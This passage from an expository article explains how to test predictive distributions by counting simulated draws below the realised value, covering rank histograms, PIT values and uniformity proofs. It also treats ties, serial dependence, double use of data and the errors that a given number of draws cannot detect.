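# Testing a predictive distribution by counting simulated observations below the realised value

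## The check and the ideas it needs

A probabilistic forecast attaches a probability to every possible outcome instead of naming a single one. A weather service might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature as a normal distribution with a mean of 14 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that economic forecasts such as the Bank of England's inflation report take the same form. Statisticians call such a forecast a predictive distribution, meaning a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody has yet observed. It is awkward to check because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one number. A reading of 17 °C at noon would not show that the forecast was wrong, since the forecast gave a chance of about 7 per cent to 17 °C or more.

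To run the check, we draw K random values from the predictive distribution and, once the outcome is known, count how many of them lie below it. If the predictive distribution is right, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, whatever the distribution's shape. Over many forecasts, the counts should therefore occur about equally often, and a lasting imbalance is evidence against the forecasts. The check needs only a way to draw from the predictive distribution, not a formula for it, so it suits forecasts produced as a set of random scenarios.

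### One forecast and seven simulated temperatures

Take the temperature forecast above and let K be 7. A simulated observation is a fresh random draw from the predictive distribution. Seven of them might be, in degrees Celsius:

12.1, 16.4, 13.7, 14.9, 11.3, 15.2, 13.0

At noon the next day the thermometer reads 14.2. This is the realised value, Y, the outcome that the check compares with the forecast. Four of the simulated temperatures (11.3, 12.1, 13.0 and 13.7) are below 14.2, so the count, A, is 4.

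The seven simulated temperatures divide the scale into eight intervals. A count of 0 means that Y fell below all seven, and a count of 7 means that it fell above them all. If the forecast is right, Y is in effect an eighth draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the eight places in the ordering, and each count has probability 1/8. That probability applies before anyone makes the draws. Once the seven numbers are known, the intervals have different widths (0.3 degrees between 14.9 and 15.2, but 1.2 between 15.2 and 16.4), and Y is more likely to fall in some than in others. These differences average out because every forecast gets a new set of draws.

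A single count, whether 4 or 0, provides little evidence about a forecast, because a correct forecast produces each of the eight possible counts with probability 1/8. Over 800 days, correct forecasts should produce each count about 100 times, even if their mean, spread and shape change from day to day.

### The PIT value and the rank histogram

The count is based on an older quantity that requires no simulation. A forecast's cumulative distribution function, F, gives the probability F(x) of a value at or below x. Evaluated at the realised value Y, it gives F(Y), the probability integral transform (PIT) value. For a continuous distribution, this is the predictive probability of a value below Y. In the example, 14.2 is a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean, and F(14.2) is 0.54.

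The fraction A/K estimates the PIT value, F(Y). For a given forecast and outcome, each simulated observation independently falls below Y with probability F(Y), so A follows a binomial distribution with mean K × F(Y). Here A/K is 4/7, or 0.57, which is close to the PIT value of 0.54 by luck, because the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.19 with seven draws. With a thousand draws, the standard deviation would be under 0.02.

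Each count corresponds to a range of PIT values. To convert a count to a single value on the PIT scale, *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) draws a random number from that range. For a count of A out of K, the range runs from A/(K + 1) to (A + 1)/(K + 1), so a count of 4 out of 7 becomes a random number between 0.5 and 0.625. This puts forecasts given as a formula and forecasts given as a few draws on the same scale. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, uses the same method to compare forecasting systems with different values of K.

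A rank histogram is a bar chart of how often each count occurred over many forecasts. With K = 7 it has eight bars. Meteorologists usually number the bars from 1 to K + 1 because they record the realised value's rank among all K + 1 values, which is the count plus one. The PIT histogram is the corresponding chart for PIT values. If the forecasts are right, both histograms are flat apart from chance variation.

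### Why a faulty forecast gives the histogram a shape

Forecasts that are too narrow, or underdispersed, have less spread than the outcomes around them. The realised value then falls below or above all the simulated observations too often, so counts of 0 and K are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. When forecasts are too wide, or overdispersed, the realised value nearly always has simulated observations on both sides, so middle counts are too common and the histogram has a central hump. A biased forecast shifts all the simulated observations in one direction. If temperature forecasts are too warm, most of the simulated observations lie above the realised temperature, so low counts are too common and the bars slope down from left to right. If the forecasts are too cold, the bars slope up.

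Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, illustrate these shapes by comparing 100,000 simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with forecasts that have known faults. The size of the effect for their three normal forecasts can be calculated directly from the normal distribution. The table shows the share of outcomes that falls in the lowest tenth, middle fifth and highest tenth of each of these forecasts and of a correct forecast.

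| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 0, s.d. 1) | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| Too narrow (mean 0, s.d. 0.75) | 17% | 15% | 17% | U |
| Too wide (mean 0, s.d. 2) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | hump |
| Too high (mean 0.5, s.d. 1) | 22% | 18% | 4% | downward slope |

In the second row, the forecast has standard deviation 0.75 and gives a 10 per cent chance to values below −0.96, but the outcomes have standard deviation 1 and fall there 17 per cent of the time. The third row shows the largest discrepancy because the forecast's standard deviation is twice that of the outcomes. The lowest tenth of the forecast lies below −2.56, and hardly any outcomes fall there.

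Inferring a forecast's fault from the shape of its histogram is less safe than predicting the shape from the fault. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that a U-shaped histogram can have causes other than too little spread, and that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat one. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) also argues that rank-based measures are insufficient on their own.

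### Calibration and accuracy

The count tests calibration, the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a forecast as calibrated if the realised value can't be distinguished from a random draw from the predictive distribution. Of the several precise versions of this idea, the relevant one for the count is probabilistic calibration, which a set of forecasts has if its PIT values, taken together, are uniformly distributed.

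A forecaster can produce uniform counts and still be rather inaccurate. A simple example can be adapted from a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. Let the outcome be the sum of two independent parts, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first part be visible in advance. One forecaster uses the visible part and issues a normal distribution centred on it, with variance 1. This is the ideal forecast, meaning that it equals the true distribution of the outcome given the information available. A second forecaster ignores the visible part and issues the same normal distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2, much as one might forecast the weather from the long-run record for the date. Both forecasters produce uniform counts, but the central 90 per cent of the ideal forecast spans 3.3 units, while that of the long-run forecast spans 4.7. The average distance between the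 middle of the forecast and the outcome is 0.8 units for the ideal forecast and 1.1 for the long-run forecast.

Anyone with a decision to make would want the ideal forecast, but the histogram doesn't show that it is better. Gneiting and colleagues call the narrowness of a predictive distribution its sharpness, and they recommend the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Statisticians rank competing forecasters with scoring rules, which assign each forecast a numerical penalty once the outcome is known. One common rule, the continuous ranked probability score, reflects sharpness as well as calibration, unlike the count, which reflects only calibration.

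### Two meanings of "approximate"

A predictive distribution usually comes from a model, which is a set of assumptions about how the quantity behaves. People call the distribution approximate for two different reasons. The model may be wrong, as when a weather model misrepresents how clouds form, or the model may be right but the computation that turns it into a forecast may be inexact. Either problem can make the counts uneven, but they need different remedies, since more computing will not fix a wrong model.

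The particle filter shows the computational kind in a pure form. It is an algorithm that tracks a hidden, changing state, such as the position of a vehicle behind noisy radar readings, by means of M weighted random samples called particles. Each particle implies a simple distribution for the next observation, and the filter's predictive distribution is their average:

p(y) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x₁) + … + p(y | x_M)]

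where x₁ to x_M are the simulated states. An average of this kind is a Monte Carlo mixture. Even under a perfect model it depends on which states the algorithm happened to draw, and it settles on the right distribution only as M grows. Elvira, Míguez and Djurić (2015), in *Adapting the Number of Particles in Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, assume that the model is correct and take uneven counts as a sign that the filter needs more particles. In earlier work on similar predictive statistics it was the model that they questioned. Nothing in the counts themselves settles which reading is right; the assumption does that work, and where it is doubtful so is the diagnosis.

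If the predictive distribution is right, the counts are exactly uniform with K = 7, and even with K = 1, so using only a few simulated observations is not an approximation in either sense. K determines the resolution of the check, not the quality of the forecast, which depends on M.

### Where the check comes from

*Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (Rosenblatt, 1952) showed how to turn several dependent continuous variables into independent uniform ones. The method evaluates the cumulative distribution function of the first variable at its observed value, then does the same for each later variable, given the values of those before it. If the data come from the stated distribution, the transformed values are uniformly distributed over the unit cube, so testing for uniformity tests the stated distribution. One test Rosenblatt suggested divides the cube into equal cells and applies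 a chi-square test to the counts in them. When the variables are successive observations in time, each conditional distribution is a forecast of the next value from the past, and the transformed values are probability integral transform (PIT) values.

Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) brought the idea to the assessment of forecasts. His prequential principle holds that one should judge predictive distributions only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecaster arrived at the distributions. Gneiting and colleagues credit Dawid, and later Diebold and colleagues (1998), with proposing the PIT value for assessing forecasts.

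Weather forecasters replaced the PIT value with a count because their forecasts come as ensembles. A centre runs its model several times, typically from slightly different starting conditions, and obtains a few dozen temperatures but no formula for F. According to Heinrich, three groups independently came up with the idea of using the rank of the observation within the ensemble. One was Talagrand's, and charts of these ranks are often called Talagrand diagrams. Another was Anderson (1996), whose *A method for producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* described the ensemble as dividing the number line into bins, each equally likely to contain the true value. He applied the method to a global atmospheric model driven by observed sea surface temperatures and found too little variability in its upper-level fields. By then the British, European and American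 forecasting centres were already drawing Talagrand diagrams for their own ensembles. The third group was Hamill and Colucci (1997). Their *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts* examined a prototype 15-member ensemble, with ten members from one American model and five from another, on 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996.

The count has since spread beyond meteorology. Elvira and colleagues brought it to particle filters, where they call the simulated observations "fictitious observations". Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use it to check Bayesian software. They simulate data from the model itself, so the model is correct by construction and the check tests only the computation. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based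 calibration* (2025) is a recent application. Elvira, Miguez and Djurić (2021), in *On the performance of particle filters with adaptive number of particles*, identify their count as the same statistic as both the meteorologists' rank and the rank used by Talts and colleagues.

Machine-learning forecasters have adopted the check unchanged. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a generative model for global weather, ranks the true value among the ensemble members at every grid cell and evaluation time. The paper gives exchangeability as the condition for a flat histogram, meaning that reordering the members and the true value must not change their joint distribution. *IRENE* (2026) applies the same chart to short-range rain forecasts for Italy, with a separate histogram for each lead time to show how calibration changes as the forecast reaches further ahead.

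Three kinds of evidence bear on how far the count can be trusted. Proofs establish what must happen when the predictive distribution is right, and how much of that result still holds when the distribution is a Monte Carlo mixture. In simulations, where the true distribution is known, one can introduce a fault and check whether the counts reveal it. Archives of real forecasts contain the faults that forecasters actually make, but the true distribution is unknown and each forecast has only one outcome.

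## Why the count is uniform when the predictive distribution is right

When the predictive distribution is right, the realised value is in effect one more draw from it. Two short proofs show that it then has probability 1/(K + 1) of falling in each of the K + 1 possible places among the K simulated observations. Both proofs require conditions that are easy to break in practice, sometimes without anyone noticing.

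### Counting the orderings

Elvira and colleagues prove the result by counting. If the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, so the K + 1 values have (K + 1)! possible orderings. These are all equally likely, because swapping two independent draws from the same distribution leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Now put the realised value in a fixed place, with n simulated observations below it. The K simulated observations can fill the other places in K! ways. So K! of the (K + 1)! orderings give a count of n, and

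P(A = n) = K! / (K + 1)! = 1/(K + 1), for n = 0, 1, …, K.

With K = 2 there are six orderings of the realised value Y and the simulated observations S₁ and S₂:

| Count | Orderings, lowest value first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y S₁ S₂ and Y S₂ S₁ | 2/6 |
| 1 | S₁ Y S₂ and S₂ Y S₁ | 2/6 |
| 2 | S₁ S₂ Y and S₂ S₁ Y | 2/6 |

The argument does not depend on the distribution's shape. A long tail or a second peak changes the distances between the sorted values but not the chance of any ordering.

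### Averaging over the PIT value

Talts and colleagues reach the same answer by a different route, which starts from the PIT value. Call it u. For a given u the count is binomial:

P(A = n | u) = [K! / (n! (K − n)!)] × uⁿ (1 − u)ᴷ⁻ⁿ

These probabilities are far from equal. In the temperature example, with K = 7 and u = 0.54, a count of 4 had probability 0.29 given the realised temperature of 14.2 °C, and a count of 0 had probability 0.004.

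The probability u that a simulated observation falls below the outcome varies from one outcome to another. If the forecast is right, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, u is at most 0.3 when the outcome falls in the lowest 30 per cent of the forecast, which happens with probability 0.3. To find the probability that n of the K simulated observations fall below the outcome, we average the binomial probability over u. The integral of uⁿ(1 − u)ᴷ⁻ⁿ from 0 to 1 is n! (K − n)! / (K + 1)!, and multiplying by the binomial coefficient gives 1/(K + 1) for every n. For K = 2, the probabilities of counts 0, 1 and 2 are the averages of (1 − u)², 2u(1 − u) and u², each of which is 1/3.

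The binomial argument is longer than the ordering argument, but it shows how an error in the forecast can make the count non-uniform. A wrong forecast generally makes u non-uniform, and the binomial probability averaged over u then need not be the same for every n.

### Dependence that does no harm

The result holds if the K + 1 values are exchangeable, even if they are not independent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives a simple example, in which the same random quantity Z is added to each of several independent draws from one distribution. The sums are dependent because they share Z, but they are still exchangeable. Adding Z to every value doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the count.

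In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general statement for a test of AI models that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Exactly one of the K + 1 values takes any given place in the ordering, such as the third lowest, so their probabilities of taking it add up to 1. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal, so each value, including the realised one, has probability 1/(K + 1) of taking that place.

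However, the simulated observations must depend on the realised value in the same way as they depend on each other. Suppose that two simulated observations and the realised value all have the same normal distribution, but the simulated observations have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the realised value. The realised value then lands between the simulated observations only 23 per cent of the time, rather than the 33 per cent expected from a uniform count, because the simulated observations tend to be close together. Counts of 0 and 2 each occur 38 per cent of the time, so the histogram is U-shaped even though the predictive distribution is right.

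Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms generate each draw by modifying the previous one, so their draws are routinely correlated. When Talts and colleagues used such draws without correction, the histogram had spikes at its ends. They recommend thinning the chain, which means keeping only draws far enough apart that their correlation is negligible.

### Why successive counts are independent

Weather on successive days is anything but independent, so it may seem odd that the counts should be. The reason lies in what a right forecast already contains. On Monday evening a forecaster issues a distribution for Tuesday's temperature, given everything known so far, including Monday's temperature and Monday's count. If that distribution is right, Tuesday's count takes each value with probability 1/(K + 1), whatever Monday was like. In particular,

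P(Tuesday's count = n | Monday's count = m) = 1/(K + 1) for every n and m.

If Monday was warm, the forecast for Tuesday is warm too, and Tuesday's count depends only on where Tuesday's temperature falls within that forecast. When the forecasts are right, Tuesday's count has the same distribution whatever Monday's count was, so the two are independent. With K = 7, each of the 64 possible pairs of counts has probability 1/64. The same reasoning extends to a run of any length. Elvira and colleagues prove this independence for the one-step forecasts of a particle filter.

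The predictive distribution is right, in the sense used here, only if it is the true distribution given all past outcomes, which makes it an ideal forecast for someone who has seen them. A forecaster who relies on the long-run record also gets uniform counts eventually, but a warm spell would give a string of high counts. Dependence between one-step counts is therefore a warning sign even when the counts are uniform, and Elvira and colleagues later proposed checking for correlation between counts as an alternative to testing their uniformity.

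### Forecasts several days ahead

When forecasts are issued every day for three days ahead, the counts for neighbouring forecasts are not independent, even if every forecast is right. The forecast issued on Monday for Thursday can't use information from Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and the one issued on Tuesday for Friday can't use information from Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. A front that arrives unexpectedly on Wednesday may therefore throw both off in the same direction. The first forecast whose period doesn't overlap with Monday's is the one issued on Thursday for Sunday.

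*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) gives a precise result for forecasts issued L steps ahead. If the forecasts are right, each count is uniform given everything known when its forecast was issued. That information includes the counts from L or more steps earlier, so counts at least L steps apart are independent. Counts closer together may be dependent.

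In his example, each value is 0.95 times the last plus a fresh standard normal shock. The ideal ten-step forecast starts from the current value, so its error comes from the next ten shocks. The error of the forecast issued one step later includes nine of the same shocks, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.89. Each count is still uniform on its own, so the expected heights of the bars are still equal. But the actual heights scatter more around them, because a hundred overlapping forecasts hold much less information than a hundred separate ones.

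Overlap between forecasts can mislead a standard test. Bröcker drew seven simulated observations for each of 100 ideal ten-step forecasts and applied the usual chi-square test, which measures how far the bars stray from equal heights and assumes independent counts. It gave a p-value of 0.0019, meaning that a histogram so uneven would come up about twice in a thousand tries if the forecasts were right and the counts independent. The forecasts were right by construction, and a test that allows for the overlap gave a p-value of 0.72. He also repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 400 forecasts each, using a version of the test designed to detect slopes and U-shapes. The p-values were again too low when he ignored the overlap.

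### Ties and discrete outcomes

Both proofs assumed that no two values are equal. Rainfall violates this assumption on dry days, when the simulated and realised values can both be zero. Suppose a correct forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of no rain, and K is 7. On a dry day, no simulated observation can be below the realised value of zero, so the count is 0. The count is therefore 0 on at least 60 per cent of days, rather than the 12.5 per cent expected if it were uniform. The excess depends on the chance of a dry day, so no single reference distribution works for every forecast.

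Breaking ties at random restores uniformity. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) count the simulated observations strictly below the realised value, then add a random integer from 0 to the number of simulated observations equal to it. If the day is dry and so are five of the seven simulated observations, the count is a random integer from 0 to 5. Kuchibhotla gets the same effect by adding a tiny random amount to each of the K + 1 values before sorting. Either way, the values become distinct but stay exchangeable, so the ordering argument applies again.

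PIT values also need randomising, since on the dry day the cumulative distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero rainfall. The randomised version, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits to Brockwell, picks a random number within the jump. Randomising adds some noise to both the count and the PIT value. If the day and all seven simulated observations are dry, the count is entirely random and carries no information about the forecast.

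Ties also occur when the quantity is continuous. Modrák and colleagues mention values so small that a computer rounds them to zero. In *DriveOddsBench*, the software that measures the distance to the car ahead sometimes loses track of the car and repeats its last reading, which can leave the real and generated videos with identical values.

### Fresh draws, all of them kept

Each forecast needs its own simulated observations. Suppose a forecaster draws seven standard normal numbers once and rescales them each day to that day's mean and standard deviation. If these numbers are the ones that produced the seven temperatures in the first example, the gap between 13.7 and 14.9 holds 23 per cent of the forecast's probability and the gap between 14.9 and 15.2 only 5 per cent. Over 800 days of correct forecasts, a count of 4 would then occur about 187 times and a count of 5 about 42 times, whereas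 fresh draws each day would give about 100 of each. More days would not help, because the gaps hold the same unequal probabilities every day.

Simulated observations must not be discarded merely because they look implausible. Doing so while keeping every realised value, however strange, narrows the forecast and treats the two unequally. Liu and colleagues therefore don't select generated videos for quality. They drop a case only when at least one of its 17 readings (16 generated and one real) fails a validity rule applied equally to all of them, so the decision can't favour either kind. They also compress the real video in the same way as the generated ones, because otherwise a measurement error peculiar to generated video could be mistaken for a bad forecast.

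### Forecasts that have already used the outcome

The last condition is that the forecaster fixes the predictive distribution before the outcome can influence it. A common method for testing statistical models, the posterior predictive check, violates this condition. The analyst fits a Bayesian model to a data set, simulates new data from the fitted model, and compares them with the data used in the fit. Statisticians call this double use of the data.

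Suppose five observations are independent and normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, about which the analyst assumes nothing in advance. The fitted model predicts a new observation with a normal distribution centred on the average of the five, with variance 1 + 1/5, where the 1/5 allows for uncertainty about the mean. But each of the five observations pulls the average towards itself, so its distance from the average has variance 1 − 1/5. Its PIT value is therefore below 0.1 only 6 per cent of the time, not 10, and above 0.9 just as rarely. The counts cluster in the middle, as if the forecast were too wide, although the model is right.

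Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that in well-behaved models the distortion fades as the data set grows. Until then it can hide real faults, because a forecast that is too narrow moves the counts towards the extremes, while using the data twice moves them back towards the middle. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes the same problem with posterior predictive p-values, which locate some summary of the data, such as its average, among the same summary of simulated data sets. These p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so the check misses bad models. But according to *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014), such a p-value can also fall below a threshold up to twice as often as it should, so a nominal 5 per cent false alarm rate might really be 10 per cent.

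Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, corrects the p-value by working out how it would be distributed if the model were true. This restores uniformity but requires two nested layers of simulation. It is simpler to keep the observation out of the fit. In the example, predicting each of the five observations from the other four gives exactly uniform PIT values, and hence uniform counts. But these values are not independent, because the five prediction errors always add up to zero, so any four of them determine the fifth. Tesso and Vehtari find that this dependence weakens as the data set grows and strengthens as the model becomes more complex, and that tests which ignore it reject too rarely.

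Predicting each observation only from those before it avoids both problems, and forecasters already do this when data arrive in time order. With only five observations, however, this method has little data to work with. The first observation has no forecast, and the forecast of the second is based on a single number.

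## What the count reveals when the predictive distribution is wrong

Suppose a forecaster always issues the same predictive distribution, but the outcomes all come from a different one. If the other conditions of the previous section still hold, any unevenness in the count's probabilities comes from the forecast's error and can be calculated exactly. Real archives mix many different forecasts, whose errors can offset each other in the pooled counts.

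### The probability of each count

Write F̂ for the forecast's cumulative distribution function. Given the outcome Y, the count is binomial, as before, and averaging over the outcomes gives the formula that Elvira and colleagues use:

P(A = n) = [K! / (n! (K − n)!)] × E[F̂(Y)ⁿ (1 − F̂(Y))ᴷ⁻ⁿ]

Here E is the average over the true distribution of Y. The earlier proof, which used the PIT value, covered the special case in which F̂(Y) is uniform.

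The forecast's error affects the count only through the distribution of the PIT value u = F̂(Y). The density of u, written r(u), is the true density divided by the forecast density, both taken at the point where the forecast's cumulative probability is u. A correct forecast has r(u) = 1 everywhere. If r(0.9) = 2, outcomes near the forecast's 90th percentile occur twice as often as the forecast implies. Since r does not depend on the outcome's units or scale, a temperature forecast and a river-level forecast with the same r have the same count probabilities.

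### A forecast with half the right spread

Suppose the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With K = 1, the single simulated observation is equally likely to fall on either side of the outcome, because both distributions are symmetric about zero. Counts of 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2, as they would for a correct forecast, so no number of these counts would reveal the error. One draw can still reveal a bias. If both standard deviations were 1 and the forecast's mean were 0.5 too high, a count of 0 would have probability 0.64.

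The fault becomes visible with K = 2. The count is 2 when S₁ − Y and S₂ − Y are both negative. Each difference has variance 1 + 4 = 5. Their covariance is 4 because they share Y, so their correlation is 0.8. Two jointly normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both negative with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 0.398 here. By symmetry, a count of 0 has the same probability, which leaves 0.205 for a count of 1. The histogram is U-shaped, as expected for a forecast that is too narrow.

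The same formula applies when the outcomes have any other standard deviation σ, with correlation σ²/(1 + σ²). For σ = 1 the correlation is 1/2, and each of the three counts has probability 1/3. As σ grows, the probabilities approach 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and as it shrinks towards zero they approach 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The fault is easier to see with more draws. With K = 3, the two extreme counts each have probability 0.346, against 0.25 for a correct forecast. With K = 7, numerical integration gives probabilities of 0.260, 0.097, 0.075 and 0.068 for counts 0 to 3, and the same values in reverse for counts 4 to 7. Each extreme count is then about twice as likely as under a correct forecast, where its probability would be 0.125.

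### How far a small error can move the counts

A forecast is never exactly right, so it matters whether a small error could upset the counts badly. de Frutos, Olmos and colleagues (2024), in *Training Implicit Generative Models via an Invariant Statistical Loss*, prove that it cannot, in the following sense. Take any function whose values lie between −1 and 1, and compare its average under the truth with its average under the forecast. If the two averages never differ by more than ε, whichever function one picks, then

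1/(K + 1) − ε ≤ P(A = n) ≤ 1/(K + 1) + ε for every n.

The proof treats the binomial probability of a count of n as a function of the outcome, with values between −1 and 1. The average of this function is 1/(K + 1) under the forecast, by the uniformity result, and P(A = n) under the true distribution. A sequel by de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), *Explicit Density Approximation for Neural Implicit Samplers Using a Bernstein-Based Convex Divergence*, states the same bound with ε as the total area between the two density curves.

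Subtracting 1/2 from the binomial probability halves the bound. The probability lies between 0 and 1, so the result never exceeds 1/2 in size, and the subtraction changes both averages equally. The halved bound is close to the best possible. Suppose that 99 per cent of outcomes follow the forecast exactly, while 1 per cent land far above anything it would produce. The area between the density curves is 0.02, so no count's probability can change by more than 0.01. The probability of a count of K is 0.99/(K + 1) + 0.01, a rise of just under 0.01.

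However, the bound is absolute, while the histogram bars get shorter as K grows. In this example with K = 7, the top count has probability 0.134 instead of 0.125, which would be hard to notice. With K = 99, it has probability 0.0199 instead of 0.01, so the last bar is about twice as tall as it should be. An error that is small by the theorem's measure can therefore produce a conspicuous bar if K is large and the error is concentrated in one tail.

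### What uniform counts imply about the forecast

The bound runs from the forecast to the counts. In practice one observes the counts and wants to know about the forecast, and this direction is weaker. Elvira and colleagues prove that if the count with K simulated observations is exactly uniform, then

E[F̂(Y)ⁿ] = 1/(n + 1) for n = 0, 1, …, K.

These are the moments of a uniform variable, so the PIT value has the right mean, mean square, and so on up to the Kth power.

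For a fixed K, the counts are uniform exactly when the first K moments of the PIT value u match those of a uniform distribution. If the counts are uniform, each has probability 1/(K + 1). A count of K means that all K draws fell below the outcome, which has probability E[uᴷ], so E[uᴷ] = 1/(K + 1). A count of K − 1 has probability K × (E[uᴷ⁻¹] − E[uᴷ]). Setting this to 1/(K + 1) gives E[uᴷ⁻¹] = 1/K, and each lower count gives the next lower moment in the same way. Conversely, P(A = n) expands into a sum of moments up to the Kth, so correct moments make the counts uniform. In the narrow forecast example, the mean of the PIT value is 1/2, as it should be, but its mean square is 0.398 instead of 0.333. The test with one draw did not detect this fault because it checks only the mean.

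If the count is uniform for every K, all the moments of the PIT value are those of a uniform variable. Moments determine a distribution on a bounded interval, so the PIT value is uniform and the predictive distribution equals the true one. (Their densities may still differ at isolated points, which affects no probability.) Elvira and colleagues draw this conclusion, and de Frutos and colleagues prove it as a separate theorem in their 2024 paper. Uniformity for a single K is not enough, and both results assume exact uniformity, which is a stronger condition than a histogram passing a statistical test.

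The first K moments are moments of F̂(Y), the probability integral transform (PIT), not of the outcome Y itself. If the largest 0.1% of outcomes each increased by a million units, the mean outcome would rise by 1,000, but each PIT moment would change by less than 0.001.

Elvira and colleagues refer in their abstract to matching moments "of the true filter", but their theorem concerns only the predictive distribution of the observation, not the hidden state that a particle filter tracks. In one of their test models, the observation is the hidden state squared, divided by 20, plus noise. A filter that predicts a state near +10 when the true state is near −10 is badly wrong about the state, yet its predictive distribution for the observation is correct. The count is therefore uniform for every K and cannot reveal the mistake. The mistake may show up at the next step, because in this model states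 of +10 and −10 usually lead to states of different size.

### Errors that K draws cannot detect

For any K there are wrong forecasts whose counts are exactly uniform, and one can write them down. In their 2025 paper, de Frutos and colleagues express each count's probability as an integral:

P(A = n) = ∫ bₙ(u) r(u) du

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and bₙ(u) is the binomial probability of a count of n when the PIT value is u. The functions bₙ are the Bernstein polynomials of degree K, so two different true distributions give the same distribution of counts whenever the difference between their density ratios integrates to zero against every polynomial of degree K or less.

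The shifted Legendre polynomials provide such a difference. There is one of each degree, they stay between −1 and 1 for u between 0 and 1, and the one of degree m, written Lₘ, integrates to zero against every polynomial of lower degree. The first few are

L₁(u) = 2u − 1
L₂(u) = 6u² − 6u + 1
L₃(u) = 20u³ − 30u² + 12u − 1

Let the PIT density be r(u) = 1 + L(u), where L is the polynomial of degree K + 1. This is a proper density because it is never negative and integrates to 1. L contributes nothing to any of the K + 1 count probabilities, so every count has probability 1/(K + 1).

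For K = 2 the density is 20u³ − 30u² + 12u, which is 0 at the bottom of the forecast's range and 2 at the top. Outcomes fall in the forecast's lowest tenth 5 per cent of the time and in its highest tenth 15 per cent of the time, yet the three counts still have probability 1/3 each. A third draw makes the error barely detectable, because the four counts then have probabilities 0.243, 0.271, 0.229 and 0.257.

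With the seven simulated temperatures of the first example, the undetectable error has degree 8. The true density of the temperature is twice the forecast's density in the far tails and 27 per cent above it at 14 °C, and the ratio of the two densities falls and rises in between. The forecast puts about a tenth of the probability in the wrong place. An eighth draw would make the error detectable in principle, but a chi-square test at the 5 per cent level would need about six million forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

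Few real forecasts go wrong in so contrived a way. A bias is mainly an error of degree 1, and a wrong spread is mainly an error of degree 2. It is therefore more useful to know how much of each kind of error survives in the counts. Let the size of the error be the average of (r(u) − 1)² over u, and let the unevenness of the counts be K + 1 times the sum of the squared differences between P(A = n) and 1/(K + 1). If the error is a multiple of Lₘ, the unevenness is a fixed share of its size:

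share = [K (K − 1) … (K − m + 1)] / [(K + 2)(K + 3) … (K + m + 1)]

The shares come from a theorem about an operator built from Bernstein polynomials. Derriennic proved it in 1981, and *Kernels for composition of positive linear operators* (2025) restates it. When an error combines several degrees, the unevenness is the sum of their contributions.

| K | Degree 1 (slope) | Degree 2 (U or hump) | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
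|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 78% | 47% | 21% | 7% |
| 20 | 91% | 75% | 56% | 38% |
| 100 | 98% | 94% | 89% | 82% |

The count cannot detect an error when it retains none of the error's squared size. It retains part of the squared size of other errors, and this part is smaller for errors that vary more rapidly with u. Two draws are enough to detect a wrong spread, but the count then retains only a tenth of the error's squared size, compared with almost half for seven draws.

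### The histogram as a blurred picture of the error

Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, describe the same loss as a form of smoothing. If P(A = n) is multiplied by K + 1, so that a flat histogram has height 1, each bar's height is a weighted average of the density ratio r. The weights follow a beta distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred at u = (n + 1)/(K + 2) with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√(K + 3)).

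This blur is wider than the bars. With K = 7, each bar covers 0.125 of the PIT scale, but near the middle the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.16. With K = 100, a bar covers 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each bar averages over a stretch several bars wide. Halving the blur takes four times as many draws. A histogram of exact PIT values doesn't have this blur, so where a formula for F̂ exists, that histogram shows the error more sharply with the same number of bars.

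The smoothing also determines how well the counts measure the size of an error. Statisticians often measure the distance between two distributions with an f-divergence. One chooses a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(r(u)) over u between 0 and 1. The choice f(t) = |t − 1| gives the area between the density curves, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which puts more weight on outcomes that the forecast considered nearly impossible. Stein and de Frutos replace r(u) with the heights of the bars:

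Dₖ = [f((K + 1) P(A = 0)) + … + f((K + 1) P(A = K))] / (K + 1)

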